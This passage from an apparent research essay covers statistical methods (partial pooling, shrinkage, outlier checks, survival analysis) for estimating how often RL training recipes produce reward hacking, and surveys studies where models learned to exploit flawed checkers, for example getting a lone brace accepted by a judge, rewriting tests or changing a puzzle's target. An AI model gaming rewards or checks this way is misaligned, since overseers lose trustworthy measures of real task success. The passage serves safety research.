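On average, the estimate moves from p toward μ by a fraction of the gap equal to the weight on μ. With M = 20, n = 10 and μ = 6%, which are close to the values for variants A to E, that weight is two thirds. A variant with p = 30% then gets an average estimate of 14%, less than half its true rate. With 100 runs instead of 10, its average estimate would be 26%.

Pooling also reduces chance variation, which can make up for the bias. The pooled estimate has a variance of np(1 − p)/(M + n)², compared with p(1 − p)/n for the variant's own rate. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. For p = 30% it is 0.0256 + 0.0023, or 0.028, which is worse than the 0.021 of the variant's own rate. For p = 5%, pooling cuts the error about eightfold:

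| True p | 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooled estimate | 5.7% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| Mean squared error, pooled | 0.0006 | 0.0050 | 0.028 | 0.054 |
| Mean squared error, own rate | 0.0048 | 0.0128 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

### The break-even rule

Pooling lowers the error of one variant's estimate when

(M/(M + n))² · (μ − p)² + np(1 − p)/(M + n)² < p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying both sides by (M + n)² and collecting the terms in p(1 − p) gives M²(μ − p)² < p(1 − p) · (M²/n + 2M). Dividing by M² leaves:

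(μ − p)² < p(1 − p) · (1/n + 2/M)

With M = 20 and n = 10, the last bracket is 0.2, and the rule holds for any p between about 1.2% and 25.5%. The lower limit exists because a variant that never exploits always has an observed rate of zero, which is correct, while its pooled estimate is always 4%. The upward bias can't exceed those 4 points, but above the upper limit the downward bias keeps growing with p.

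The range of p over which pooling helps depends on how strongly the team pools. Its upper limit is about 41% with M = 5 but only about 18% with complete pooling. More runs also narrow the range, because the variant's own rate becomes a more accurate estimate. With 100 runs and M = 20, the upper limit is 19%.

The team doesn't know p, so it can't use the rule to decide whether to pool a particular variant. But it can calculate in advance how bad a variant would have to be for pooling to make that variant's estimate worse, and consider whether any of its recipes might be that bad.

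### Lower average error, worse estimate for the worst variant

Suppose four variants have p = 5% and a fifth has p = 30%, with μ and M still at 6% and 20. The expected total squared error is 0.040 for the five separate rates and 0.030 for the pooled estimates. Pooling reduces the total by a quarter but raises the fifth variant's squared error by a third.

Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, apply James and Stein's method to quality scores for heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals. The method's guarantee covers only the total error. In this case the method cuts the estimated total squared error from 10 to 4.5, and moves the lowest-scoring hospital from 2.15 standard deviations below the state average to 0.67 below. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would agree to trade errors between hospitals as if they all counted equally,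 and point out that the guarantee fails when the weights are unequal enough. In the example with five variants, pooling is worse overall if an error on the fifth variant counts more than about 2.4 times as much as an error on any other variant.

Safety teams usually have reason to use unequal weights, because underestimating the exploit rate of the variant most prone to exploits can lead them to train or release a model that cheats. Suppose a team rejects any recipe with an estimated rate of at least 20%. In ten runs of a variant with p = 30%, the variant's own observed rate reaches that limit if there are two or more exploits, which happens 85% of the time. Its pooled estimate reaches the limit only if there are five or more, which happens 15% of the time.

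Overestimating a variant's exploit rate also does harm. Using separate counts, the team would reject a variant with p = 5% about 9% of the time, which wastes roughly 490 GPU-hours of training, based on the compute used for Deng and colleagues' larger model, and might leave the team with a worse recipe. Using pooled estimates, the team would almost never reject it.

The team can keep the pooled estimates and lower its limit. With ten runs of every variant, pooling doesn't change how the variants rank, so a 10% limit on the pooled estimates rejects the same variants as a 20% limit on the separate rates. When variants have different numbers of runs, the ranking can change. A variant with 2 exploits in 5 runs has a higher separate rate than one with 5 in 20 (40% against 25%) but a lower pooled estimate (12.8% against 15.5%).

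Stopping early on a low estimate carries a similar risk. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a UK AI Security Institute package that stops sampling a finished model's answers once the estimate is precise enough. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so sampling continues longer. A team could likewise require more runs of variants with no observed exploits before declaring them safe.

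### When some variants get more runs

Teams often add runs to a variant after it first misbehaves. Suppose four variants have p = 2% and get 5 runs each, while a fifth has p = 40% and gets 30 runs. The first four produce 0.4 exploits on average and the fifth produces 12, so the combined rate is about 12.4 in 50, or 25%. The plain average of the five probabilities is 9.6%. In general, the combined rate exceeds the plain average by

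covariance of n and p across the variants / average n

which here is 1.52/10, or 15.2 points. Multiplying every variant's runs by ten would leave this gap unchanged.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show a similar effect with people's ratings of language models' answers. They drew samples in which answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

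Medical statisticians use the term informative cluster size when the size of a group is related to its outcomes. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives the example of hospitals whose size is related to staff experience or level of care. Few researchers check for it. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found that 37 of the trials it reviewed, just over half, used methods that assume cluster size is not informative, and only one of those 37 added an analysis without that assumption. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends comparing the average over groups with the average over individuals as a simple check. For the five variants, the two averages would be about 10% and 25%.

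Giving each variant equal weight removes the bias when the run numbers are fixed in advance. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) reaches the same result by weighting each observation by the inverse of its group's size. But equal weights create a new bias if the team adds runs in response to exploits. Suppose every variant has p = 2% and gets 5 runs, plus 25 more if any of the first 5 exploits. Variants with no exploits in their first 5 runs keep a rate of 0%, while the extra runs dilute the early exploits of the others. The average of the variants' own rates is then only 0.5%, although the total exploits divided by the total runs would still be close to 2%. The team can avoid this bias by using only the first 5 runs of each variant for the average, and all of a variant's runs for its own estimate.

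A hierarchical model weights each variant roughly by its effective number of runs, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so its estimate falls between the equally weighted average and the rate from the combined count. With M = 20, the fifth variant in the first example gets three times as much weight as each of the others, and the estimated average is about 18%. With M = 2.8, which matches the actual spread of those five probabilities, the estimate is about 12%.

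The likelihood is still valid if the team adds runs only because of exploits in the table. If it adds them for another reason, such as a known bug in one environment, the number of runs gives information about p that the model doesn't use.

Variants with fewer runs can also have higher exploit rates. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examines a similar problem in the model behind Hospital Compare, a US government website that publishes death rates after heart attacks. The model pulled small hospitals' estimated death rates strongly towards the national average, although small hospitals tend to have higher death rates. Fitted to two years of data and tested on the next six months, it predicted a death rate of 23.1% for patients at the 747 smallest hospitals, but the actual rate was 28.3%. Letting the average depend on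 the number of patients a hospital treated raised the prediction to 28.4%.

The same could happen if larger models were more prone to exploits and too expensive to train many times. Partial pooling would then pull their estimated exploit rates towards those of the smaller, safer models.

### One outlier weakens pooling for all

So far μ and M have been known. When the team estimates them from the same table, an unlike variant also affects the estimates for all the others. Adding variant F, with four exploits in ten runs, lowered the moment estimate of M from about 20 to 5. The more F exploits, the further M falls:

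| F's exploits in 10 runs | F not included | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior strength M | 20.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Estimate for A (0 exploits) | 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Estimate for E (2 exploits) | 10.6% | 17.2% | 19.7% | 20.0% |

If F always exploits, partial pooling is almost the same as no pooling. A's estimate is then 0.3%, which is far too optimistic after only ten clean runs. In *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation*, Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa (2021) prove the corresponding result for normally distributed measurements, that every group's estimate and interval return to their unpooled values as one group's value moves towards infinity. They propose a fitting method that gives extreme observations less influence, so that an outlier keeps its own estimate and the other groups still pool.

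Another remedy is to limit how far pooling can move any estimate. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, use such a limit and move the estimates towards a centre that a few extreme groups can't shift much. Their guarantee covers the largest error among the groups as well as the average. They prove it for normal measurements, but a rough version of the limit is easy to calculate for exploit counts. With μ = 6% and ten runs, the standard error of an observed rate is about 7.5 points. If pooling can move an estimate by at most that much, A stays at 4%, E gets 12.5% instead of 10.7%, and F gets 32.5% instead of 17.3%. A variant with p = 30% would then have a bias of at most 7.5 points instead of 16.

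### Two clusters of variants

A single beta distribution fits badly when the variants fall into two groups. Suppose half of a large family has p = 2% and the other half has p = 40%. The average is 21%, and the beta distribution with the same mean and variance has M = 3.6. Its density is highest at zero and falls from there, with no peak near 40%. Its best estimate for a new recipe is 21%, a rate that no variant in the family has.

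The estimates for single variants are also wrong. The second row below comes from the fitted beta distribution, and the third from a model that knows the two rates:

| Exploits in 10 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single beta distribution | 5.6% | 12.9% | 20.3% | 27.6% | 35.0% |
| Two known groups | 2.3% | 9.4% | 35.7% | 39.9% | 40.0% |

A variant with two exploits has an 89% chance of belonging to the group with p = 40%, but fitting the beta distribution gives an estimated rate of 20%. A mixture of shared distributions can represent such a family if the team has enough variants to find the groups.

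Pooling with the wrong distribution still lowers the average squared error in this family by about a quarter, because shrinkage can do this with only the mean and variance of the true rates. The error falls for the variants with p = 40% but nearly doubles for those with p = 2%.

Corani and colleagues tested pooling in simulations where the true differences between two classifiers formed two clusters, at 0.5 and 2 percentage points. Pooling cut the mean squared error by half or more, whether they used 5, 10 or 50 data sets. But the clusters were only 1.5 points apart, and a separate estimate had a typical error of 1.9 points, so the data could hardly distinguish them and a value in between was a sensible estimate. Ten runs are often enough to distinguish clusters of exploit rates at 2% and 40%.

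Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, found a larger failure in real counts. Brown fitted each method to 567 players' results from the first three months of the 2005 baseball season, then predicted the rest of the season for the 499 of them who had more than ten further attempts. Pitchers had hits in 15% of their attempts and other players in 25%, and the better hitters also got more attempts. Each method's total squared error, as a share of the error from using each player's own average, was:

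| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| One average for all players | 0.85 |
| Partial pooling, spread estimated by maximum likelihood | 0.90 |
| Partial pooling, spread estimated by moments | 0.59 |
| Pooling without an assumed shape for the distribution | 0.51 |

Maximum likelihood gave most weight to players with many attempts, whose averages were close together, so it underestimated the spread and pulled every player's estimate too close to the mean. The moment method weighted players equally and did much better, although it assumed the same normal distribution. When the number of runs varies between variants, a team should compare both estimates of M before relying on either.

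### Checking the model

A posterior predictive check simulates new tables of counts from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. To test whether the variants belong to one distribution, the team should draw new probabilities from the beta distribution and then draw counts from those probabilities, as a *Comment* (2008) on checking hierarchical models recommends. If the team simulated from each variant's own estimate instead, the simulated counts would resemble the real ones partly because those estimates came from the real counts.

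This check can still miss an outlier that has already widened the fitted distribution. When the fit includes F, each simulated variant has about a 10% chance of at least four exploits in ten runs, and at least one of the six variants reaches four in 46% of simulated tables, so F does not look unusual.

Leaving out one variant is a stronger test. When the team fits the distribution to variants A to E, a new variant has a 1.3% chance of having at least four exploits, so F stands out. When the team leaves out E instead, a count at least as high as E's has a 23% chance. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008), the paper that prompted the comment, describes a related check that compares what a group's own data imply with what the other groups imply. The check detected the outlying group in a test data set. The paper warns that such checks produce one p-value per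 group, and some will be small by chance. If six variants were drawn from the distribution fitted to A to E, at least one would have four or more exploits about 7% of the time.

These checks are weak with ten runs per variant. A variant with p = 30% has three exploits or fewer 65% of the time, so it will often pass. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) adds that valid p-values are harder to guarantee in hierarchical models. A second check, which George and colleagues used for the small hospitals, adds up the predictions for variants that share a feature missing from the model, such as a new environment. Five runs of one variant are usually too few to show that its estimate is wrong. But if the estimates for eight such variants add up to two expected exploits in 40 fresh runs, five of each variant, and seven occur, the model is probably wrong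 about that environment.

Cross-validation, which predicts left-out data from the rest, can help the team choose between pooled and separate estimates. Hong and colleagues used it to choose a model with partial pooling across their laboratory tasks. Kawano and colleagues developed a version that estimates total error, because a pooled estimate can have a small variance but a large bias. For the fifty runs of A to E, predicting each run from the others gives a total squared error of 3.09 with separate rates and 2.94 with one combined rate. Most of both totals comes from the three exploits, so the comparison gives little evidence about which method is better. Leaving out single runs also tests only predictions for variants the team has already trained, so the team would have to leave out whole variants to test predictions for a new recipe.

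The team should publish the pooled and separate estimates together, with the values of μ and M. F's own rate is 40%, and its pooled estimate is 17% or 31%, depending on whether F's runs were included in fitting the distribution. Both pooled estimates lie inside the exact 95% interval from F's own runs, 12.2% to 73.8%, so that interval doesn't show which is better. Ten more runs of F would reduce the weight on the distribution fitted to A to E in its pooled estimate from 67% to 51%.

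## What repeated runs show about learning rate, model size and environment

How much pooling helps depends on how much the true exploit probabilities differ between real variants. The spreads used so far came from an invented team or from medical trials. In 2026, several groups trained models repeatedly while changing one part of the recipe, and their results give a first idea of which changes matter.

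### Learning rate

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, ran the most complete learning-rate experiment. Their model is tiny, with about 100,000 parameters, and learns to multiply two single digits. There are 64 problems, and the checker accepts the correct product plus one wrong answer for each problem. In one environment all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer, and in another each problem accepts a different one. The researchers trained ten seeds at each learning rate and measured the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, before and after training. These are the numbers of runs, out of ten, in which that share rose:

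| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer on every problem | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Different wrong answer on each problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the same wrong answer everywhere, tripling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 raised the count from 5 to 10. If the rate made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time. The moment estimate of ρ is 0.68 over the four lowest rates, excluding the highest because training diverged there. M is therefore about half a run, and partial pooling would give each learning rate's own ten runs 95% of the weight.

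In the other environment, a team that had tried only the three lowest learning rates would have seen no rise in 30 runs, and complete pooling would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of a rise at 9.5%. At the next rate on the grid, the share rose in all ten runs. The bound was reasonable for the rates the team had tried, but it did not hold at the higher one.

Teams often make much smaller changes than these. If the log odds of an exploit change smoothly with the logarithm of the learning rate, the first three counts in the upper row imply that a 20% increase in the rate adds roughly 0.2 to 0.5 to the log odds. The upper figure comes from adding half an exploit and half a clean run to the count of 10, as Firth's penalty would. An increase of this size would raise a p of 50% to between 55% and 62%, and a p of 6% to between 7% and 10%. These shifts are small compared with the chance variation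 in ten runs, so pooling across such variants would do little harm. The estimate is rough because it comes from thirty runs of a toy model.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as an exploit. In the ten runs at a learning rate of 0.001 with the same wrong answer everywhere, the share of wrong answers started at about 13% and ended at 2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%. The count is five if any rise qualifies, three if the rise must be at least five percentage points, and one if the final share must exceed half. A team that pools its own runs with published ones has to apply the same definition to both.

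The effect of learning rate can also depend on the environment. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that most runs at a faster rate drifted under the default answer checker, apparently towards answers that only that checker accepts. It also reports that 24 seeds ran at twice the usual rate without drift when a stricter checker was used as the reward.

The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Deng and colleagues tested their simulator on eight recipes for a four-billion-parameter model, with ten runs each. Seven recipes used a learning rate of 7 × 10^−5 and one used 3 × 10^−5. The paper does not list how many runs of each recipe reached the onset, the step at which half of the sampled answers exploit the reward. But the researchers did split each recipe's ten runs into two halves many times and compare the halves. At the lower rate, the halves always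 had the same median and 20th-percentile onset. A single run with an early onset would normally have lowered the 20th percentile of its half, so probably none of the ten runs reached the onset before training ended.

At the faster rate, the medians of the two halves differed by 9% to 45% on average. This is possible only if at least three of the ten runs reached the onset, and most probably did. So several runs exploited at the faster rate, which was 2.3 times as high as the slower one, where probably none did. The comparison does not isolate the learning rate, because the slow recipe also used a different random order of problems, and the only other recipes with that order sampled more answers per problem.

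The slower rate may also have only delayed the exploit. If an exploit grows in proportion to the learning rate, as it does in the simulator, a run that reaches the onset at step 100 with the faster rate would reach it at about step 233 with the slower one. Runs of the larger model in this environment lasted 193 steps on average. The difference in p is real for a recipe that stops there but may disappear in a longer one.

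### Answers per problem and problem order

Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem tended to make the onset earlier. For the hypothetical exploit that the model produces once in 10,000 answers, going from 16 to 64 answers per problem (256 to 1,024 per step) raises the chance of seeing it in the first ten steps from 23% to 64%. A team should therefore include this setting as a predictor in a regression instead of treating the variants as exchangeable.

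Problem order has a less obvious effect. Many teams put easy problems first because it helps learning, but runs with that order reached onset earlier than runs with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. The orders they picked with the simulator nearly doubled the time to onset, so order can matter as much as settings that teams vary more deliberately.

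The order of the problems also seems to change how much runs of the same recipe differ. When the problems most prone to exploits came last, the median onsets of two sets of five runs differed by 45% on average, compared with 9% when easy problems came first. The beta-binomial model allows the average rate to vary between recipes, but it has no separate parameter for how much onset times vary between runs of the same recipe. If onset times vary widely and training stops in the middle of their range, some runs will exploit and others will not, whereas a narrow range gives counts near zero or near the total.

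### The checker and the difficulty of the problems

Lyu and colleagues trained one starting model against four language-model judges, which differ in the worthless answers they accept. They ran three seeds per judge on hard problems and three on easy ones:

| Judge | Exploited runs, hard problems | Exploited runs, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
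| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On hard problems, 7 of the 12 runs across the judges were exploited, or 58%. The chi-square statistic is 9.26 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a moment estimate of ρ of (9.26/3 − 1)/2, or 1.04. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, this estimate implies no pooling. If the seven exploited runs had fallen at random among the twelve, a pattern this uneven would occur 4.5% of the time.

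A ρ of 1 would mean that each judge leads to exploits either always or never, but the third judge had one exploited run in three. Maximum likelihood gives a more sensible M of about half a run. Each judge's own three runs then get about 86% of the weight, and the observed counts are about eight times as probable as under complete pooling. Twelve runs are too few to estimate M precisely, but they make an M of 20 look implausible for this kind of change.

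R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek judge and is more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, while the DeepSeek judge did so on only 13%. Accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to which environments to pool, because the two judges have similar accuracy but differ widely in how easily they can be exploited.

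A newer version of a judge can remove an exploit. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never accepted it and accepted no other test string on more than 1.5%. Lyu and colleagues did not train against the newer judge because they expected it to reward cheating answers too rarely for an exploit to take hold. On three held-out judges, 5 of 9 runs exploited the judge, but they admitted only judges with a substantial weakness, so that rate does not apply to judges in general.

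Difficulty made at least as much difference as the judge. The 24 runs form 12 pairs. The runs in each pair share a judge, starting model and seed, but one used hard problems and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs only the run on hard problems exploited, and the reverse never happened. An exact test gives a p-value of 1.6%. The hard and easy sets also drew on two sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Pooling the easy runs with the hard ones would halve the estimated exploit rate to 7 in 24, or 29%, which would be inaccurate for both sets.

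Difficulty and judge are also hard to use as separate terms in a regression. The four judges differ widely on hard problems and not at all on easy ones, so their effect depends on difficulty. In a model with one effect for judge and one for difficulty, both estimates would have to go towards infinity to fit the zeros.

Li and colleagues show why counting the flaws in a checker is a poor measure of how similar two environments are. All 64 problems share one set of weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, while a problem that rejects the answer makes it less likely. They started from models trained to produce two kinds of wrong answer: one that every problem accepted, and others that were each accepted by only one problem. They then applied two patches, one for each kind, and each patch removed 64 accepted errors.

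After training at a learning rate of 0.001, the model got 98.7% of the problems right with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. An audit that counts accepted errors would give the two patched checkers the same score, although one still had the dangerous flaw.

Changing a prompt's wording may matter less, at least once the model knows about the exploit. Golechha and colleagues trained an Olmo model with a prompt that described the available exploits. For each run, they added a different sentence to the prompt, ranging from a warning against cheating to a request to cheat, or added nothing. All six runs learned to exploit, and the one with the request to cheat did so earlier. With one run per wording, the lower 95% bound on the average p is 61%.

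### Runs that share a starting model

Several of these counts contain fewer independent runs than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in hard problems and did 21 runs on them, crossing seven judges with three fine-tuned starting models, one per seed.

Sharing starting models across runs helps when comparing judges. The runs with the R1-Distill and DeepSeek judges started from copies of the same three models, so the difference between 3 of 3 and 1 of 3 cannot come from the starting model. But sharing makes the estimated exploit rate of the whole recipe, including fine-tuning, less precise. With seven runs per starting model and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance of the combined rate rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, so the 21 runs give about as much information as 13 independent runs. If the starting model fully determined the outcome, they would give only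 as much as three.

The seeds are not exchangeable either, because each seed fixed how often the fine-tuning data contained each kind of cheating answer. The DeepSeek judge was exploited only with seed 1, the only seed for which the exposure score (the expected number of rewarded cheating answers per step) exceeded the lowest value at which any exploit occurred. So its count of 1 in 3 probably reflects the mixture of cheating answers in the data more than chance, and a fourth run with a new mixture could have a quite different p.

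Six later runs each used a different starting model, and all six exploited. The researchers trained only starting models that had already shown a high exposure score, so the result supports their prediction but doesn't measure how often a recipe leads to an exploit without that selection.

In the study by Golechha and colleagues, the two seeds for each model also start from the same fine-tuned model. In the multiplication experiment, the seed sets the initial weights and the accepted wrong answers, so its counts include variation from sources that the other two studies hold fixed. Pooling across the studies would mix three kinds of repeated run, even if the recipes were alike.

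### Model family, size and earlier training data

Khalifa and colleagues found no simple relation between model size and exploits. Among the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit. The general Qwen2.5 model at 7B and the coding model at 3B did not.

The paper does not report repeated seeds, so each model appears to be a variant with a single run, and the results don't show how much outcomes vary between runs. The differences after fine-tuning are easier to interpret because so many outcomes changed at once. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 15,599 examples from a stronger model, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) cheated. Afterward, Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with 7 or 8 billion parameters that did not learn to exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not exploited before, cheated on 96% of test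 problems.

Exploits stayed near zero throughout when Qwen2.5-7B was trained again without the cheating examples. The two recipes differ in about one example in eighty, which would look minor in a list of settings. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated runs. All three runs with planted cheating answers produced exploits, and none of three matched runs without them did. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a split that extreme 10% of the time, but the direction agrees with the larger experiment.

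The amount of cheating in the data had a more gradual effect. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about three billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B ended at an exploit rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, and the share of cheating examples only changed how soon it got there. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the others. With a threshold of one half, the mixture doesn't affect Llama's count but may affect Qwen's. If a rise of five points is enough to count as exploiting, all nine fine-tuned models qualify.

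Fine-tuning can also change which exploit a model finds. Qwen2.5-3B, trained only with reinforcement learning, always cheated by changing the puzzle's target number. Qwen2.5-7B, after the contaminated fine-tuning, cheated by rewriting the test. A table of total exploit counts would combine the two. If the team wants to know whether a particular flaw needs fixing, it will need to count each exploit separately, which will make each count even smaller.

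*Verifier Errors in RLVR* used two mixtures of fine-tuning data, and the difference between them did not matter. With both, the share of correct answers fell from about 31% to below 3% while the checker's acceptance rate rose to about 99%. Both starting models already cheated in more than half of their answers, so training had little room to produce different outcomes. The agreement supports pooling recipes whose starting models already cheat that often, but not recipes in which the exploit starts out rare.

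Golechha and colleagues ran one of the few studies that repeat runs across both model family and size. They taught four models about the exploits through synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts, and then trained them without mentioning the exploits in the prompt. The Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, exploited in both seeds, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion, did so in neither. Within each family, the outcome was the same at both sizes despite a four- to sixfold difference. The split between families, 4 of 4 runs against 0 of 4, would occur by chance 3% of the time if the eight runs were independent.

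The models also differed in their earlier training, since only the GPT-OSS models had been trained as assistants before the researchers began. The environment matters too, because all four models learned to exploit when the prompt described the exploits. A team that estimated the effect of family from the runs with documents alone would have wrongly predicted that GPT-OSS is safe in both settings.

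Exploit rates can also differ between model families. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes Qwen 3 models that learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly, if at all, in reinforcement learning. The group then fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the cases and Qwen fewer than 5%.

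GPT-OSS was the family less prone to exploits in one study and the more prone in the other. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies compared GPT-OSS with different families and used different kinds of training, and EleutherAI's percentages are shares of one model's answers, not counts of runs. But a team cannot take a fixed "GPT-OSS effect" from one environment and use it as a prior in another.

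Size can also change the effect of another setting. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three training algorithms under a flawed reward, in models that handle images and text. At two billion parameters, GRPO resisted exploits far better than DAPO and RLOO. At eight billion, DAPO was about as resistant as GRPO, and only RLOO remained much worse. A team that pooled DAPO with RLOO because they behaved alike in the small model would have been wrong about the larger one.

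### When a zero means too little training

A clean run shows only that the exploit did not emerge before training stopped, which can mean little if training was short. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* studies a simple game in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning ran for about a million steps and the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The new runs tested ways of preventing this, used 768 to 3,072 steps, and showed no cheating. The best of them completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% for the original safe method. The paper attributes the absence of cheating at least partly to the short training.

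A team can check whether its runs were too short by taking a variant known to exploit and training it for the same number of steps. If ordinary training also produces no exploits in 3,072 steps, zeros at that length are not evidence about the other variants. Pooling those zeros would wrongly lower the estimates for variants that had trained long enough.

The three unplanted runs of Lyu and colleagues have the same weakness. Their starting model produced so few cheating answers that its exposure was below 0.03. At that exposure, the line they fitted to their exploiting runs predicts onset at around step 10,000, but training stopped at step 300. This extends the line to exposures more than sixty times lower than any in the data, so the predicted step is unreliable. Still, 0 of 3 runs exploiting is what one would expect by step 300 whether or not the exploit would eventually emerge.

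Too little training is hard to spot from the score alone. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared learning rates over 80 steps on school mathematics. At the slowest rate, accuracy had reached 45.4% and was still improving, not far below the 52.6% at the best rate. But entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are for each next piece of text, was 0.516 at the slowest rate and 0.143 at the best. At the fastest rate, accuracy reached 47.8% at step 30 and then fell to 37.2%. Counting exploits at step 80 would therefore compare a model that was still learning, one that had finished and one that was getting worse.

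Longer training is the simplest remedy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains for enough steps that any exploit has time to develop fully, then reports the percentage of seeds that exploited. That percentage includes runs in which the model's accuracy fell below half its starting value, because the researchers regard this as a way of cheating the monitor. A team that records such collapsed runs separately would have to add them to its exploit counts before pooling its counts with the paper's.

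Training for more steps does not always give a clearer result. Golechha and colleagues saw several runs in which the model learned to exploit, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to exploit again more firmly. A team that stopped during the collapse would have recorded the run as clean or failed.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes better use of clean runs. It treats a clean run as exploit-free up to its last step and leaves later steps unknown. Lyu and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature multiplies the chance of an event at any given moment. They estimated that a pattern with 2.7 times the exposure was about 10.5 times as likely to take hold at any step (interval 5.1 to 58.8). A team can use this approach to combine runs of different lengths without giving short clean runs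 the same weight as long ones, but the team needs to record the step of each exploit and the last step of every clean run.

### Differences that nobody has tested

Almost all the experiments above use exploits that the researchers planted or that some recipes find in nearly every run. The counts therefore cluster at zero and at the maximum, the pattern that produces the highest estimates of ρ. A team whose average exploit rate is 6% may see a much smaller spread between recipes, because the same change in log odds moves a small probability by only a few percentage points. No published experiment has repeated several similar recipes often enough to measure the spread at such low rates.

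The changes were also large, including a threefold change in learning rate, a different judge and a different family of models. A team probably most wants to pool over small changes, such as a 20% higher learning rate, a new version of the training software or a few hundred replaced problems. The toy model suggests that a small change in learning rate has a modest effect, and there is no evidence from repeated runs for the others.

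Repeated runs are scarcest for the largest models, which cost the most to train. The largest language model with ten seeds per recipe has four billion parameters, and the largest with two seeds per recipe has 120 billion. Deng and colleagues plan to publish their data, which could narrow part of this gap. With about ten runs for each of 33 recipes, anyone could count how many runs had reached the onset by a chosen step and estimate ρ separately for changes in order, learning rate and answers per problem.
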